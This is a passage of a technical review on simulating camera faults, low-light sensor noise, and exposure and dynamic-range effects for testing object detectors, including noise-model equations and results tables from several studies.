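| Bad-pixel correction fault | 23.5 | 15.6 | 12.6 | 10.6 | 9.1 |

The gamma fault is mildest at level 2, probably because the setting is close to the correct value there. Lens obstruction hardly changes from one level to the next, so testing all five levels adds little to testing one.

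The bad-pixel row helps to explain why dead pixels looked harmless on KITTI. Turning 0.1 per cent of a picture's pixels black leaves its PSNR at about 30 dB or higher, even if all of those pixels were white (calculated from the definition of PSNR). The mildest bad-pixel fault in the larger catalogue has a PSNR of 23.5 dB, so the catalogue simulates similar faults at much greater strength than the KITTI test. Neither gives evidence of how many pixels fail in cameras on the road.

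Becker and colleagues also tested newer detectors on the 16 failures and found that some caused abrupt losses in performance, unlike the patterns they saw with the ImageNet-C filters. This supports testing such faults separately, but it does not show that the injected versions are accurate.

### Failures that happen together

Both catalogues inject one failure at a time, but a car's camera can have several at once and also sits behind a windscreen. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* classifies 30 "noise factors", an engineering term for anything outside the designer's control that degrades a system's output, not only random image noise. The classification adapts a framework for lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

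The analysis identifies obstruction and distortion by the windscreen as two factors that are always present and independent of each other. Both were modelled and applied separately and together, and the combined loss was not the sum of the two separate losses. A tester therefore cannot estimate the effect of a dirty, distorting windscreen by adding up single-failure results. The 26 failures that Ceccarelli and Secci list include no windscreen effects, because their analysis begins at the lens.

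Even if the factors act independently, their combined loss is less than the sum of their separate losses. Suppose dirt alone makes a detector miss 10 per cent of cars and distortion alone makes it miss 20 per cent. If the effects are independent, the detector finds 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of cars and misses 28 per cent, rather than 30. A combined loss well above or below 28 per cent would show that the factors interact.

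### Strengths set by hand, on finished pictures

The choice of setting can matter more than the type of failure. FastBox kept its clean score of 87 with one rain picture but fell to 38 with another, so the average for rain depends largely on which five pictures Ceccarelli and Secci chose. Their mildest blur averages over a single pixel, which changes nothing. Their noise settings range from 0.2 to 5, with no units given. They describe 5 as excessive, but if it is a standard deviation on the usual scale of 0 to 255, it is a quarter as strong as the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. A reader cannot match any of these settings to a particular camera.

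Their brightness settings are also hard to interpret because of the tone curve. For a simple curve with a gamma of 2.2, multiplying a finished picture's pixel values by 1.5 corresponds to about 2.4 times as much light.

Adding a fault to the finished image is least realistic when the real fault occurs inside the ISP. To imitate failed noise reduction, Ceccarelli and Secci added independent noise to KITTI images that the cameras had already processed, so the added noise lacks the grain that demosaicing gives real noise.

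Some researchers now inject faults earlier in the image pipeline. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) introduces RAW-Bench, which adds low light, blur, sensor noise and CMOS damage to RAW images from two existing datasets, one for object detection and one for labelling every pixel. The defects then pass through the later ISP steps, but a tester still has to decide how much of the sensor to damage.

Ceccarelli and Secci did not compare any injected failure with the output of a damaged camera. They took their dirt and scratch images from a visual-effects supplier. The main findings of the 16-failure catalogue are comparisons between detectors on injected images. Becker and colleagues measured how far each image departs from its clean original, but that does not show whether the image resembles the real fault.

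A direct check of the simulated defects would need two cameras of the same model side by side on a car, one of them with a known defect such as a scratched lens or a failing row of pixels. Testers would inject that defect into the good camera's images and see whether a detector misses the same cars in both sets. Until someone does this, the catalogues are useful as lists of defects to test, but their AP losses are not estimates of how much a broken camera would reduce detection performance.

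## Sensor noise in low light

Ceccarelli and Secci had to choose their defect strengths by hand, but a tester can measure a particular camera's noise with only a lens cap and an evenly lit white surface. Researchers have built noise models from such measurements and compared them with real dark photographs, first by training denoising networks and later by running detectors.

### From a fixed noise level to a sensor model

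The three models below describe a RAW image in units of electrons, because each photon a pixel detects frees one electron. I is the average number of electrons the pixel would collect over many identical exposures, and x is the number the camera records for one exposure.

The simplest model adds constant Gaussian noise, with the same standard deviation σ at every brightness:

x = I + N(0, σ²)

N(0, σ²) is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². ImageNet-C adds Gaussian noise to the finished image, whereas this model adds it to the RAW image.

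The Poisson-Gaussian model separates shot noise from read noise:

x = P(I) + N(0, σ_read²)

P(I) is a draw from the Poisson distribution with mean I, so its variance is also I. Read noise is independent of it, so the variances add to give a total of I + σ_read². Many programs replace the Poisson draw with one from a normal distribution with mean and variance I, which works well for bright pixels but not for very dark ones. A pixel that collects 2 electrons on average collects none in 13.5 per cent of exposures, while the matching normal distribution gives an impossible negative count about 8 per cent of the time.

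Wei, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising*, added the errors that a sensor's electronics make in near darkness. They write their model in the camera's output steps. Dividing by the gain K, the number of output steps per electron, gives:

x = P(I) + T(λ, σ_T) + R + Q

T is read noise with a long tail, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a bell curve. It follows a Tukey lambda distribution, and each sample is σ_T × (p^λ − (1 − p)^λ) / λ, where p is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.14 the distribution is nearly a bell curve, and smaller values of λ give longer tails. A bell curve puts about one value in 16,000 more than four standard deviations from the mean, or about 760 pixels in a 12-megapixel image. As λ approaches 0, the rate rises to about one in 700, or 17,000 pixels, which stand out as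 isolated specks.

Row noise, R, shifts every pixel in a row by the same amount, drawn once per row from N(0, σ_row²), producing faint horizontal stripes. Averaging 64 neighbours along a row cuts independent read noise of 3 electrons to about 0.4 but leaves a row shift of 0.5 electrons unchanged.

Q is quantisation noise, the rounding error of the converter. It is equally likely to take any value between −q/2 and q/2, where q is the number of electrons in one output step.

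### A dark pixel and a bright one

A pixel's signal-to-noise ratio is its signal divided by the standard deviation of its noise. In the Poisson-Gaussian model, this is I / √(I + σ_read²). With read noise of 3 electrons, the ratio is 20 / √29, or 3.7, for a pixel that collects 20 electrons, and 2,000 / √2,009, or about 45, for one that collects 2,000. Read noise accounts for 31 per cent of the noise variance in the dark pixel and less than half a per cent in the bright one.

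No single Gaussian level reproduces both ratios:

| Noise model | Noise at 20 electrons | Ratio at 20 | Noise at 2,000 electrons | Ratio at 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson-Gaussian | 5.4 | 3.7 | 44.8 | 45 |
| Fixed level, set for the dark pixel | 5.4 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 371 |
| Fixed level, set for the bright pixel | 44.8 | 0.45 | 44.8 | 45 |
| Fixed level, compromise | 15.5 | 1.3 | 15.5 | 129 |

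If the tester sets the noise level to suit the bright pixel, the noise hides the dark one. A compromise level is still wrong by a factor of almost three for both pixels.

Simply darkening a photograph makes the opposite error and leaves too little noise. Dividing a 2,000-electron pixel by 100 gives the right brightness for a 20-electron pixel, but it also divides the noise by 100, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays at 45, twelve times too high.

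The Poisson-Gaussian model and the one by Wei and colleagues give nearly the same signal-to-noise ratio. Adding row noise of 0.5 electrons and rounding to steps of 2 electrons lowers the dark pixel's ratio only from 3.71 to 3.68. The models differ mainly in the specks and stripes they produce.

### Measuring the parameters

Photographs of an evenly lit surface, called flat-field frames, give the gain. Once the black level is subtracted, the mean of such a frame in output steps is K × I and its variance is K × mean + K² × σ_read². Plotting variance against mean at several light levels gives a straight line with slope K. Suppose two frames have means of 400 and 1,200 and variances of 202.25 and 602.25. The slope is 400 / 800, or 0.5 steps per electron. The line meets the vertical axis at 2.25, so the read noise is √2.25 = 1.5 steps, or 3 electrons.

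Wei and colleagues estimate the other parameters from bias frames, which are taken in a dark room with the lens cap on and the shortest exposure time. No light reaches the sensor, so any variation in the image comes from the electronics. Averaging each row gives an estimate of that row's shift, because the random errors of thousands of pixels nearly cancel out. A statistical test found no evidence that these shifts depart from a bell curve.

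They then subtract the row shifts and fit a Tukey lambda distribution to the remaining noise, choosing the λ that fits best. In one fit, this distribution reached an R² of 0.972 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.886 for a Gaussian. The best λ differed between cameras. They repeat the measurement at several ISO settings, which control the gain, and fit a line relating gain to noise strength. A simulator can then draw a random gain and a plausible noise strength for it.

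### What each component adds

To test the components, Wei and colleagues trained the same denoising network repeatedly on clean RAW images, adding a different simulated noise each time. They ran each version on real Sony photographs taken with 1/100 to 1/300 of the normal exposure and compared its output with long exposures of the same scenes. They also trained one network on real pairs of short and long exposures. The scores are PSNR in decibels.

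| Training noise | 1/100 exposure | 1/250 | 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant Gaussian | 36.10 | 31.87 | 30.99 |
| Shot noise added, as a bell curve | 37.08 | 32.85 | 31.87 |
| Shot noise as a true Poisson draw | 38.31 | 34.39 | 33.37 |
| Read noise with a long tail | 39.10 | 36.46 | 35.69 |
| Row noise added | 39.23 | 36.89 | 36.01 |
| Quantisation noise added | 39.27 | 37.13 | 36.30 |
| Real noisy pairs | 38.60 | 37.08 | 36.29 |

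The network trained as well on simulated noise with every component included as it did on real pairs. At the shortest exposure, the long tail gave the largest gain (2.3 dB), followed by the true Poisson draw (1.5 dB), while row and quantisation noise gave about 0.3 dB each. The components were added one after another, so a different order might have divided the gains differently.

The advantage depends on the camera. Wei and colleagues also photographed ten indoor scenes with four cameras. On a Sony at 1/200 of the normal exposure, their model beat the Poisson-Gaussian approximation by 4.4 dB, but on a Canon EOS 700D the simpler model was ahead by about 0.25 dB. On all four cameras, training on their model's noise gave a higher PSNR than training on real pairs, probably because the pairs all came from one Sony camera and the network learned that camera's noise.

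### Calibrated formulas against learned noise

Some researchers train a neural network to generate noise by imitating real photographs instead of writing down formulas. Several such generators had outperformed the Poisson-Gaussian model on SIDD, a set of smartphone photographs. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising*, found that these comparisons took the formula's parameters from the image files, where phones store their own estimates of their noise. They measured the parameters on the same phone models, using flat-field and dark frames, and got very different values. The PSNR of a denoising network trained on each kind of noise shows how much this mattered:

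| Training noise | Galaxy S6 | iPhone 7 | Google Pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson-Gaussian, values from the image file | 34.64 | 44.58 | 36.65 |
| Noise Flow (learned) | 44.68 | 48.29 | 45.15 |
| Camera-aware GAN (learned) | 45.00 | 55.48 | 45.96 |
| Poisson-Gaussian, measured values | 45.38 | 56.71 | 46.48 |
| Model of Wei and colleagues, measured values | 45.39 | 56.73 | 46.43 |

Measuring the parameters raised the score by 10 to 12 dB, putting the formula ahead of both learned generators. Adding the extra components of Wei and colleagues made almost no difference. These photographs had normal exposures, and the phones' read noise was already nearly Gaussian, with λ close to 0.14.

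On the Sony camera, which of the two models did better depended on the light level. The Poisson-Gaussian model was better by 0.4 dB at normal exposure. The model of Wei and colleagues was better by 0.8 dB at 1/100 of that exposure, and by 1.6 or 2.6 dB at 1/200 (the paper gives two figures for the Poisson-Gaussian result).

Zhang and colleagues also modeled read noise without a formula. They simulated shot noise, then added patches cut from real dark frames, aligned with the Bayer pattern to preserve stripes and other fixed patterns. This matched or beat every other method in their tests. Drawing single pixels at random instead of patches destroyed the patterns and lowered the result by 1.8 dB on the Sony at the shortest exposure.

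Wei and colleagues had found calibration less critical, since parameters drawn from three other cameras gave comparable results on a fourth. The two findings are compatible if a network works with a wide range of realistic noise but not with wrong values, such as the phones' stored estimates.

Later work agrees that the right model depends on the sensor and the light. In *SNIC* (2025), a set of simulated noisy photographs, the calibrated Poisson-Gaussian model was highly accurate for Sony sensors, but real dark frames were more accurate for iPhone sensors. *Learning to See in the Extremely Dark* (2025), which calibrates Canon and Sony cameras in an optical laboratory, nevertheless treats the Poisson-Gaussian model as inadequate in extremely low light. According to *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025), most physical models include only additive noise and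 omit multiplicative noise. *Dark Noise Diffusion* (2025) also reports that physical models still don't fully match real noise.

### Evidence from detectors

All of these scores measure denoising, and a detector may respond quite differently.

Cleaner images do not always help a detector. In *Dark-ISP*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran an established denoising network on real dark RAW images before detection. On LOD, a set of 2,230 photographs from a Canon camera, the detector scored 64.7 per cent mAP after denoising and 67.3 per cent after ordinary ISP processing. On a set of Nikon photographs, it scored 22.2 per cent after denoising and 27.4 per cent after ordinary processing. They suggest that a detector depends more on images being similar to those its network was first trained on than on their being clean.

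Their results also give a rough check on a simulated dark dataset, which they made by converting ordinary COCO pictures to RAW-like images and adding the noise of Wei and colleagues. Under ordinary processing, feeding the detector RAW data instead of 8-bit colour raised its score from 59.1 to 67.3 on the real LOD images, but only from 21.4 to 21.5 on the simulated ones. The two datasets use different scoring rules, but the simulation clearly did not reproduce most of the benefit of RAW data. One likely reason is that its images began as 8-bit pictures, so they lacked the extra detail of a real RAW file.

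Lin, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline*, compared noise models by training a detector with each. They darkened COCO pictures, added one of four kinds of noise, and trained YOLOv11n, a small detector, for 100 epochs on each version. Their own method uses a network to estimate the strength of the shot, read, quantisation, banding and periodic noise (a regular pattern caused by electrical interference) in a real noisy image. A simulator then adds noise of those strengths to the clean pictures. They tested all four detectors on real Sony frames taken at the highest ISO setting.

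| Training noise | AP, IoU 0.5 to 0.95 (%) | AP at IoU 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant Gaussian | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| Poisson-Gaussian | 25.2 | 29.2 |
| Starlight (learned generator) | 25.3 | 28.5 |
| Estimated from real images | 29.9 | 32.3 |

Changing from constant Gaussian to Poisson-Gaussian noise gained 6.7 points, and their own method gained another 4.7.

The test has only 16 scenes, though, and its labels came from running a pretrained YOLOv11n on clean versions of them. Any object that this detector missed counts as absent, including four bowls in one picture. The noise estimates also came from the test dataset, so part of the last gain may reflect better-matched noise strengths rather than a better list of noise types. Lin and colleagues report no score for a detector trained on darkened pictures without noise, so the table does not show how much adding noise helps. They also add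 all the noise to finished images, without the correlation that an ISP produces.

*Instance Segmentation in the Dark* (2023) tests where in the pipeline to add noise. It uses Mask R-CNN, a network that draws a box and an outline around each object, and 669 real dark RAW images from a Canon camera. Trained on normally lit finished pictures, the network scored 36.6 per cent AP for its boxes. Converting the training pictures to RAW-like images raised this to 39.6, and adding the noise of Wei and colleagues without the conversion raised it to 40.6. Doing both gave 45.2, close to the 46.1 of a network trained on real dark RAW images. The gain from doing both (8.6 points) exceeds the two separate gains combined (7.0), which supports adding noise to RAW data rather than to finished pictures. The experiment does not compare the full noise model with a simpler one.

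It also measures the effect of rounding. Reducing the real dark images from 14 bits to 10 lowered the box score only from 46.1 to 45.9, but reducing them to 8 bits lowered it to 42.7.

### Testing one detector on real and simulated darkness

The studies above mostly train on simulated noise, but a tester wants to know whether a trained detector fails in the same way on simulated and real images. Pais, Faccio and colleagues examined this in *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026), using a person detector already trained on real RAW images from a Sony camera. They converted well-lit RAW images to electrons, reduced the light, adjusted the noise to follow the Poisson-Gaussian model and converted the result back to output steps. They measured brightness as the average number of electrons per pixel inside each person's box.

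One study simulated progressively darker images of the same 500 brightly lit people in two ways. It either kept the gain fixed, so the image values fell with the light, or raised the gain to compensate, as a camera's automatic ISO does.

| Electrons per pixel | mAP, gain unchanged | mAP, gain raised |
|---|---|---|
| 1,697 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 235 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 101 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
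| 11 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

At 25 electrons, the detector lost half its score with the gain unchanged but only about a tenth with the gain raised. Most of the loss in the first column therefore comes from image values far below those in the detector's training data, and only a small part comes from noise. A tester who darkens RAW images without raising the gain would greatly overestimate the harm from low light.

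Pais and colleagues then compared simulated darkness with real darkness. They paired well-lit people with people of similar size in real low-light photographs, darkened each well-lit image until the two matched in electrons and gain, and repeated this with three separate groups of 500 pairs. The detector scored 0.30 on the real dark images and 0.31 on the simulated ones. Darkening without correcting the noise gave 0.33, and leaving out both the noise correction and the gain adjustment gave 0.26. Matching the read noise and black level as well as the gain left the score at 0.31.

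The agreement in overall scores is encouraging, but the two halves of each pair show different people in different scenes, so the test cannot show whether the detector misses the same individuals in both. Darkness also had little effect on this detector in the real photographs, where mAP stayed between 0.28 and 0.35 from the darkest tenth of the range to the brightest, so the simulation had little degradation to reproduce. At a strict overlap threshold (an IoU of 0.8), the detector scored somewhat higher on the simulated images than on the real ones (0.18 against 0.15). Pais and colleagues suggest that the detector may be responding to a difference between the two kinds of image, or that people may have labelled the real dark images less precisely.

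### When the noise model changes the result

Lin and colleagues saw a large effect and Pais and colleagues a small one, partly because they used the noise differently. Lin and colleagues used it as training material, so their detector had to learn from it what darkness looks like. Pais and colleagues tested it on a detector that had already seen many real dark images. A detector trained only on daylight images could react more strongly to the same change of noise model, but Pais and colleagues did not test one.

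How much the shape of the read noise matters also depends on brightness. Shot noise variance equals the signal I in electrons, so it matches the variance of a 3-electron read noise at 9 electrons per pixel. Well above that level, shot noise dominates and the shape of the read noise hardly matters. In well-lit scenes, noise of any kind barely affects detection. Below 9 electrons, long tails and row stripes make up a growing share of the error. This agrees with the denoising results, where the model of Wei and colleagues outperformed the others only at a hundredth of the normal exposure or less.

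Object size should also matter, because a detector can combine many pixels. Suppose a person produces a signal of 20 electrons per pixel against a background of 25. The difference of 5 is slightly smaller than the noise of 5.4 in a single pixel, but it is 3.7 times the noise when averaged over 16 pixels and about 9 times when averaged over 100. A nearby pedestrian would therefore remain visible at a noise level that hides a distant one a few pixels wide. Pais and colleagues found a mAP of 0.11 for the smallest tenth of people and 0.57 for the largest, but they did not vary size and light together.

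Detectors can also respond differently to the same noise because their networks average by different amounts. The standard ResNet design shrinks its feature maps partly by keeping one value in four and discarding the rest, which removes no noise. *Instance Segmentation in the Dark* replaced this step with plain averaging and raised the box score from 45.2 to 45.7. A filter that adapts to the image content raised it to 46.4.

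The evidence favours setting the gain correctly and using Poisson-Gaussian noise with measured parameters when testing large objects at dusk. The denoising results give reason to add long-tailed noise and row noise when testing distant pedestrians on an unlit road. None of these detection experiments compares the two noise models on RAW images from one camera, so they don't show how many more pedestrians a detector would miss under the fuller model.

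## Exposure and dynamic range: simulated shifts and real captures

In the detector tests by Pais and colleagues, leaving the gain too low did far more harm than the noise that comes with darkness. A simulator therefore has to reproduce how a camera sets its exposure using shutter time, aperture and gain. Shutter time is how long each pixel collects light. Aperture is the width of the lens opening, expressed as an f-number (the focal length divided by the opening's diameter), so a higher number means a narrower opening. Most cameras label gain as ISO.

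The light that reaches the sensor is proportional to t / N², where t is the shutter time and N the f-number. Each doubling or halving of that light is one stop. Gain makes the picture brighter without adding light. A pixel that collects 2,000 electrons in 1/60 of a second collects 500 in 1/240. Four times the gain restores the brightness, but the signal-to-noise ratio still falls from 45 to 22, assuming a read noise of 3 electrons.

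### The limits of a single exposure

A sensor's dynamic range is its full-well capacity (the number of electrons a pixel can hold) divided by its read noise. A pixel that holds 10,000 electrons and has a read noise of 3 electrons has a range of 3,333 to 1, or about 70 dB (20 × log₁₀(3,333)). Raising the gain narrows the range, because the converter reaches its maximum value before the pixel is full. At eight times the gain, the same pixel reads as white at 1,250 electrons. If the read noise stays at 3 electrons, the range drops to 52 dB.

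The dynamic range of natural scenes can exceed 100,000 to 1, or 100 dB, according to *Smart Cameras* (2020). The view from inside a tunnel towards a sunlit exit is a hard case because the frame contains both daylight and an unlit wall. Suppose this view spans 100,000 to 1 and each pixel can hold 10,000 electrons. An exposure that just avoids clipping the brightest part gives the darkest part 0.1 electrons per pixel, far below the read noise. An exposure long enough to give the darkest part 10 electrons clips everything brighter than a hundredth of the maximum, so a car outside the tunnel may not be visible.

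Many sensors extend their dynamic range by merging a long exposure with a short one. If the short exposure lasts a sixteenth as long, the sensor can record light sixteen times brighter, and the range in the example grows from 70 to about 95 dB.

Merging causes defects of its own. An object that moves between the two exposures can leave a double edge. An LED traffic light, which flashes too fast for people to notice, may be off for the whole short exposure. The noise also jumps where the merged picture switches from one exposure to the other. Just below the switch, a pixel in the long exposure holds almost 10,000 electrons and has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. Just above it, a pixel in the short exposure holds only 625 electrons and has a ratio of 25, so a smooth bright surface can turn grainy partway across.

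### Auto-exposure and its delay

A camera's auto-exposure controller measures the brightness of one frame and uses it to set the exposure of a later one. A simple version is:

E_next = E × (T / m)^k

E is the current exposure, m the average brightness of the frame before the tone curve, T the target brightness and k the speed of the correction. At k = 1 the controller applies the full correction in one step.

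Clipping slows auto-exposure because a fully white frame doesn't show how overexposed it is. Suppose a car leaves a tunnel, the scene becomes 64 times brighter (6 stops), and the controller's target is 18 per cent of the sensor's maximum. The first frame is entirely white. The controller measures 100 per cent, although the true level is about 1,150 per cent, so it cuts the exposure by a factor of only 5.6. The second frame is also white, the third falls to 37 per cent, and the fourth is correct.

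Real controllers often correct more slowly to avoid flicker. At k = 0.1, the example needs 23 frames to come within one stop of the target. At 30 frames a second and 100 km/h, the car travels about 21 metres in that time. Correcting too strongly can make the exposure overshoot and oscillate. *Gradient-based Camera Exposure Control for Outdoor Mobile Platforms* (2017) compared two update rules and found that the linear one did this, while the nonlinear one rarely did.

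The controller also has to divide the exposure between shutter time and gain. *Artificial Tripartite Intelligence* (2026), a sensing design for machines that act in the physical world, limits shutter time during motion to avoid blur and raises the ISO to compensate. Its minimum shutter time and maximum ISO depend on the light level. If a scene needs ISO 400 at 1/60 of a second, shortening the shutter time to 1/240 requires ISO 1,600. With a cap of ISO 800, the image is one stop too dark.

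### Why scaling a finished picture fails

Many testers imitate a change of exposure by multiplying a finished image by a constant, which is inaccurate for both brightening and darkening. For example, two patches of sky that would yield 12,000 and 32,000 electrons in a pixel that holds at most 10,000 both clip to the same white. A real exposure a quarter as long records 3,000 and 8,000 electrons, so the clouds are visible. Dividing the clipped image by four gives 2,500 for both patches, a flat grey. Undoing the tone curve first, even perfectly, does not restore the lost difference.

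Brightening a dark picture does not accurately simulate a longer exposure because it amplifies the noise along with the signal. The 20-electron pixel from the low-light example still has a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.7 after brightening, whereas an exposure eight times longer would collect 160 electrons and raise the ratio to 12.3. Brightening also spreads the few 8-bit levels in the shadows further apart, which can produce visible bands.

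Physics-based simulation avoids both errors by starting from the light in the scene. To simulate exposure, the scene values must have no upper limit, and the simulator needs a controller that chooses the settings from frame to frame. The 2017 exposure-control study did a simple version of this by rendering ordinary images from high-dynamic-range photographs at any chosen exposure time. *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024) computes the physical light in labelled driving scenes, passes it through models of the optics and sensor, and uses the simulation to compare two sensors that extend dynamic range within a single shot.

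### ImageNet-ES: photographs of a screen

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, changed the exposure of a real camera instead. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each of 200 categories, on a television in a blacked-out room and photographed them with two lamps on and again with both off. In each lighting condition, they shot half of the pictures at 64 combinations of ISO, shutter time and aperture and the other half at 27, and took five auto-exposure shots of every picture. The dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs.

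The 27 settings of the test half run from 1/1,000 of a second at f/16 and ISO 250 to 1/4 of a second at f/5 and ISO 16,000. These values imply that the brightest setting makes a picture about 164,000 times brighter than the darkest, a difference of about 17 stops. No working camera would use most of these settings for the same scene, so the average over all of them is a poor measure of everyday performance.

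The table gives the percentage of pictures that each network classified correctly, for seven of the eleven networks tested. The best manual setting is the one that turned out to give the highest accuracy.

| Network | Original pictures | Auto-exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50, more data and heavy digital distortion in training | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
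| ResNet-152 | 87.6 | 41.1 | 54.3 | 83.3 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3 | 62.0 | 66.2 | 86.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

The two networks at the bottom, which were trained on far larger image collections, held up best. EfficientNet-B3 is a seventh the size of SwinV2-B and scored lower on the originals, but it scored higher under auto-exposure. Such reversals were rare. Across all eleven networks, accuracy on the originals largely predicts the ranking under auto-exposure, with a rank correlation of about 0.93 (calculated from the published scores).

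Auto-exposure did worse than the average manual setting for most of the networks. Baek and colleagues attribute this to cameras setting exposure to please human viewers, and say that some of the pictures the networks classified best looked washed out to people.

### Training on digital corruptions

Baek and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in six ways and tested each version on the ImageNet-C filters and on their own photographs. The digital changes to the training pictures were either mild (colour shifts and fewer tones) or heavy (DeepAugment and AugMix, which distort the pictures strongly). For three of the versions, they replaced half of the training pictures with real photographs from the other half of the dataset.

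| Added to the training | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping only | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Mild digital changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Mild and heavy digital changes | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Real photographs | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Real photographs and mild changes | 85.8 | 51.4 | 54.5 |
| Real photographs and all digital changes | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

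The first version lost 35 points on the filters and 36 on the photographs. The match is mostly a coincidence, because each average depends on which severity levels or camera settings it includes.

Training with heavy digital distortion raised the score on the filters by 6.4 points but lowered it on the photographs by half a point, so the version with the second-best score on the filters had the worst score on the photographs. A developer who chose a training method by its ImageNet-C score would have gained nothing on these photographs. Training on real photographs raised the ImageNet-ES score by 6.2 points, but some of that gain may come from learning the look of one television and camera.

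The ResNet-50 with heavy distortion in the first table seems to contradict this, as it scored 21 points above the plain version under auto-exposure. But it also trained on more images, so the comparison cannot show which change helped.

### Printed pictures and six lights

ImageNet-ES can be criticized for using a television as a stand-in for real objects. A television produces its own light, while a road sign or a pedestrian mostly reflects the light that falls on it. Switching the lamps on or off therefore changed accuracy under auto-exposure by only 2 to 4 points.

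In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) responded with ImageNet-ES Diverse. They printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 sheets of matt PVC and photographed them with the same camera under six combinations of lamp brightness and direction, producing 192,000 images.

Averaged over 12 network set-ups, accuracy was 90.7 per cent on the original pictures, 59.8 per cent on the auto-exposed photographs of the television and 34.2 per cent on those of the prints. A random manual setting gave higher accuracy than auto-exposure on the television (65.6 per cent) but lower accuracy on the prints (21.4 per cent).

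The same paper introduced Lens, a method that photographs a scene with many settings and keeps the picture on which the network is most confident. Lens reached 85.6 per cent accuracy on the television and 59.8 per cent on the prints. Using the correct answers to choose the best setting for each picture and network gave 95.4 and 77.3 per cent. These figures are optimistic limits, because a network that gets 27 tries at a picture will sometimes be right by luck.

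Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, used both datasets to test whether digital edits can replace real changes in exposure. They tested seven methods that adapt a network to each test picture as it arrives, giving each method extra copies of the auto-exposed photographs with altered brightness, hue and saturation. Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 8.1 points for all seven methods on the television images, and it fell for six of them on the prints.

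Their method combines predictions from the five real exposures whose effect inside the network is closest to that of clean pictures. It scored 87.9 per cent on the television and 67.3 per cent on the prints, while the seven methods scored at most 58.2 and 41.7 per cent on auto-exposed images. Most of the gain came from finding one good exposure, since a single well-chosen photograph scored 86.9 and 66.7 per cent.

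### Photographing the prints again

The size of these gains depends on how badly auto-exposure did. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, checked this by reprinting 20 of the 1,000 pictures and photographing them with a different camera under five brightness levels. They varied the print size and lens zoom, and ran the same 12 network set-ups on their own photographs and on the published photographs of the same 20 pictures.

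| Photographs | Auto-exposure | Lens | Best setting for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ImageNet-ES Diverse | 28.4 | 49.0 | 74.6 |
| Small print | 53.9 | 52.3 | 79.2 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9 | 59.5 | 81.3 |
| Large print | 86.3 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.0 | 95.8 |

Lens beat auto-exposure by 21 points on the published photographs but trailed it slightly in all four new set-ups. Enlarging the print raised accuracy under auto-exposure by 32 points with no change to the camera or the light. Much of the loss on the prints may therefore come from how people printed and photographed them, although 20 pictures are a small sample.

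Yuan and colleagues suggest that the original camera may have set its exposure for the large white sheet around each picture, which would leave the picture too dark. Size alone cannot explain the difference in scores. The cropped picture typically fills about 0.2 per cent of the frame in the published photographs and about 0.3 per cent in the new small-print photographs, yet the new ones scored 25 points higher. The camera, lamps and print quality also differed, and the comparison does not separate their effects. It also covers only prints, so it does not test the television results.

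They then photographed four scale models (a dog, two cars and a frog) under three lights. Auto-exposure scored 62.5 per cent and Lens 51.4 per cent. This is weak evidence because it covers only 12 combinations of object and light, but the difference is in the same direction as with the new prints.

### From classifiers to driving detectors

The classification results do not apply directly to detectors. For *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) photographed 100 arrangements of everyday objects, such as cups and keyboards, at 1,000 lux (an overcast day) and 10 lux (twilight). They took 37,558 photographs, varying shutter time, aperture and ISO in one-stop steps, and tested 23 classifiers and 16 detectors on them.

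The classifiers did best within two stops of the camera's automatic setting and lost more accuracy in underexposed pictures than in overexposed ones. The detectors declined more steeply, even within those two stops, and did worse in overexposed pictures. A tester who relied on the classifier results would concentrate on dark images and overlook the bright ones, where the detectors are weaker. The detectors lost accuracy mostly because they missed objects, and the boxes they did draw stayed fairly accurate.

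Kotseruba and Tsotsos also compared groups of photographs of the same scene, taken at almost the same exposure but with different camera settings. For some detectors, the rate of missed objects varied widely within nearly 20 per cent of these groups. A simulator that matches only overall brightness would not reproduce that variation.

SNAP's objects are large and stand still in front of a plain cloth, so it provides little evidence about distant pedestrians. ImageNet-ES Diverse includes only a few example pictures of dogs for detection.

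A photographed picture also cannot test dynamic range. Highlights clipped in the original stay blank on the television or print, however short the new exposure. Under even light, white PVC reflects very roughly a hundred times as much light as black ink, a range of about 40 dB, which the 70 dB sensor in the earlier example covers easily. These datasets show the effects of wrongly exposing an ordinary scene, but not those of a scene such as a tunnel exit, where no single exposure is right for the whole frame.

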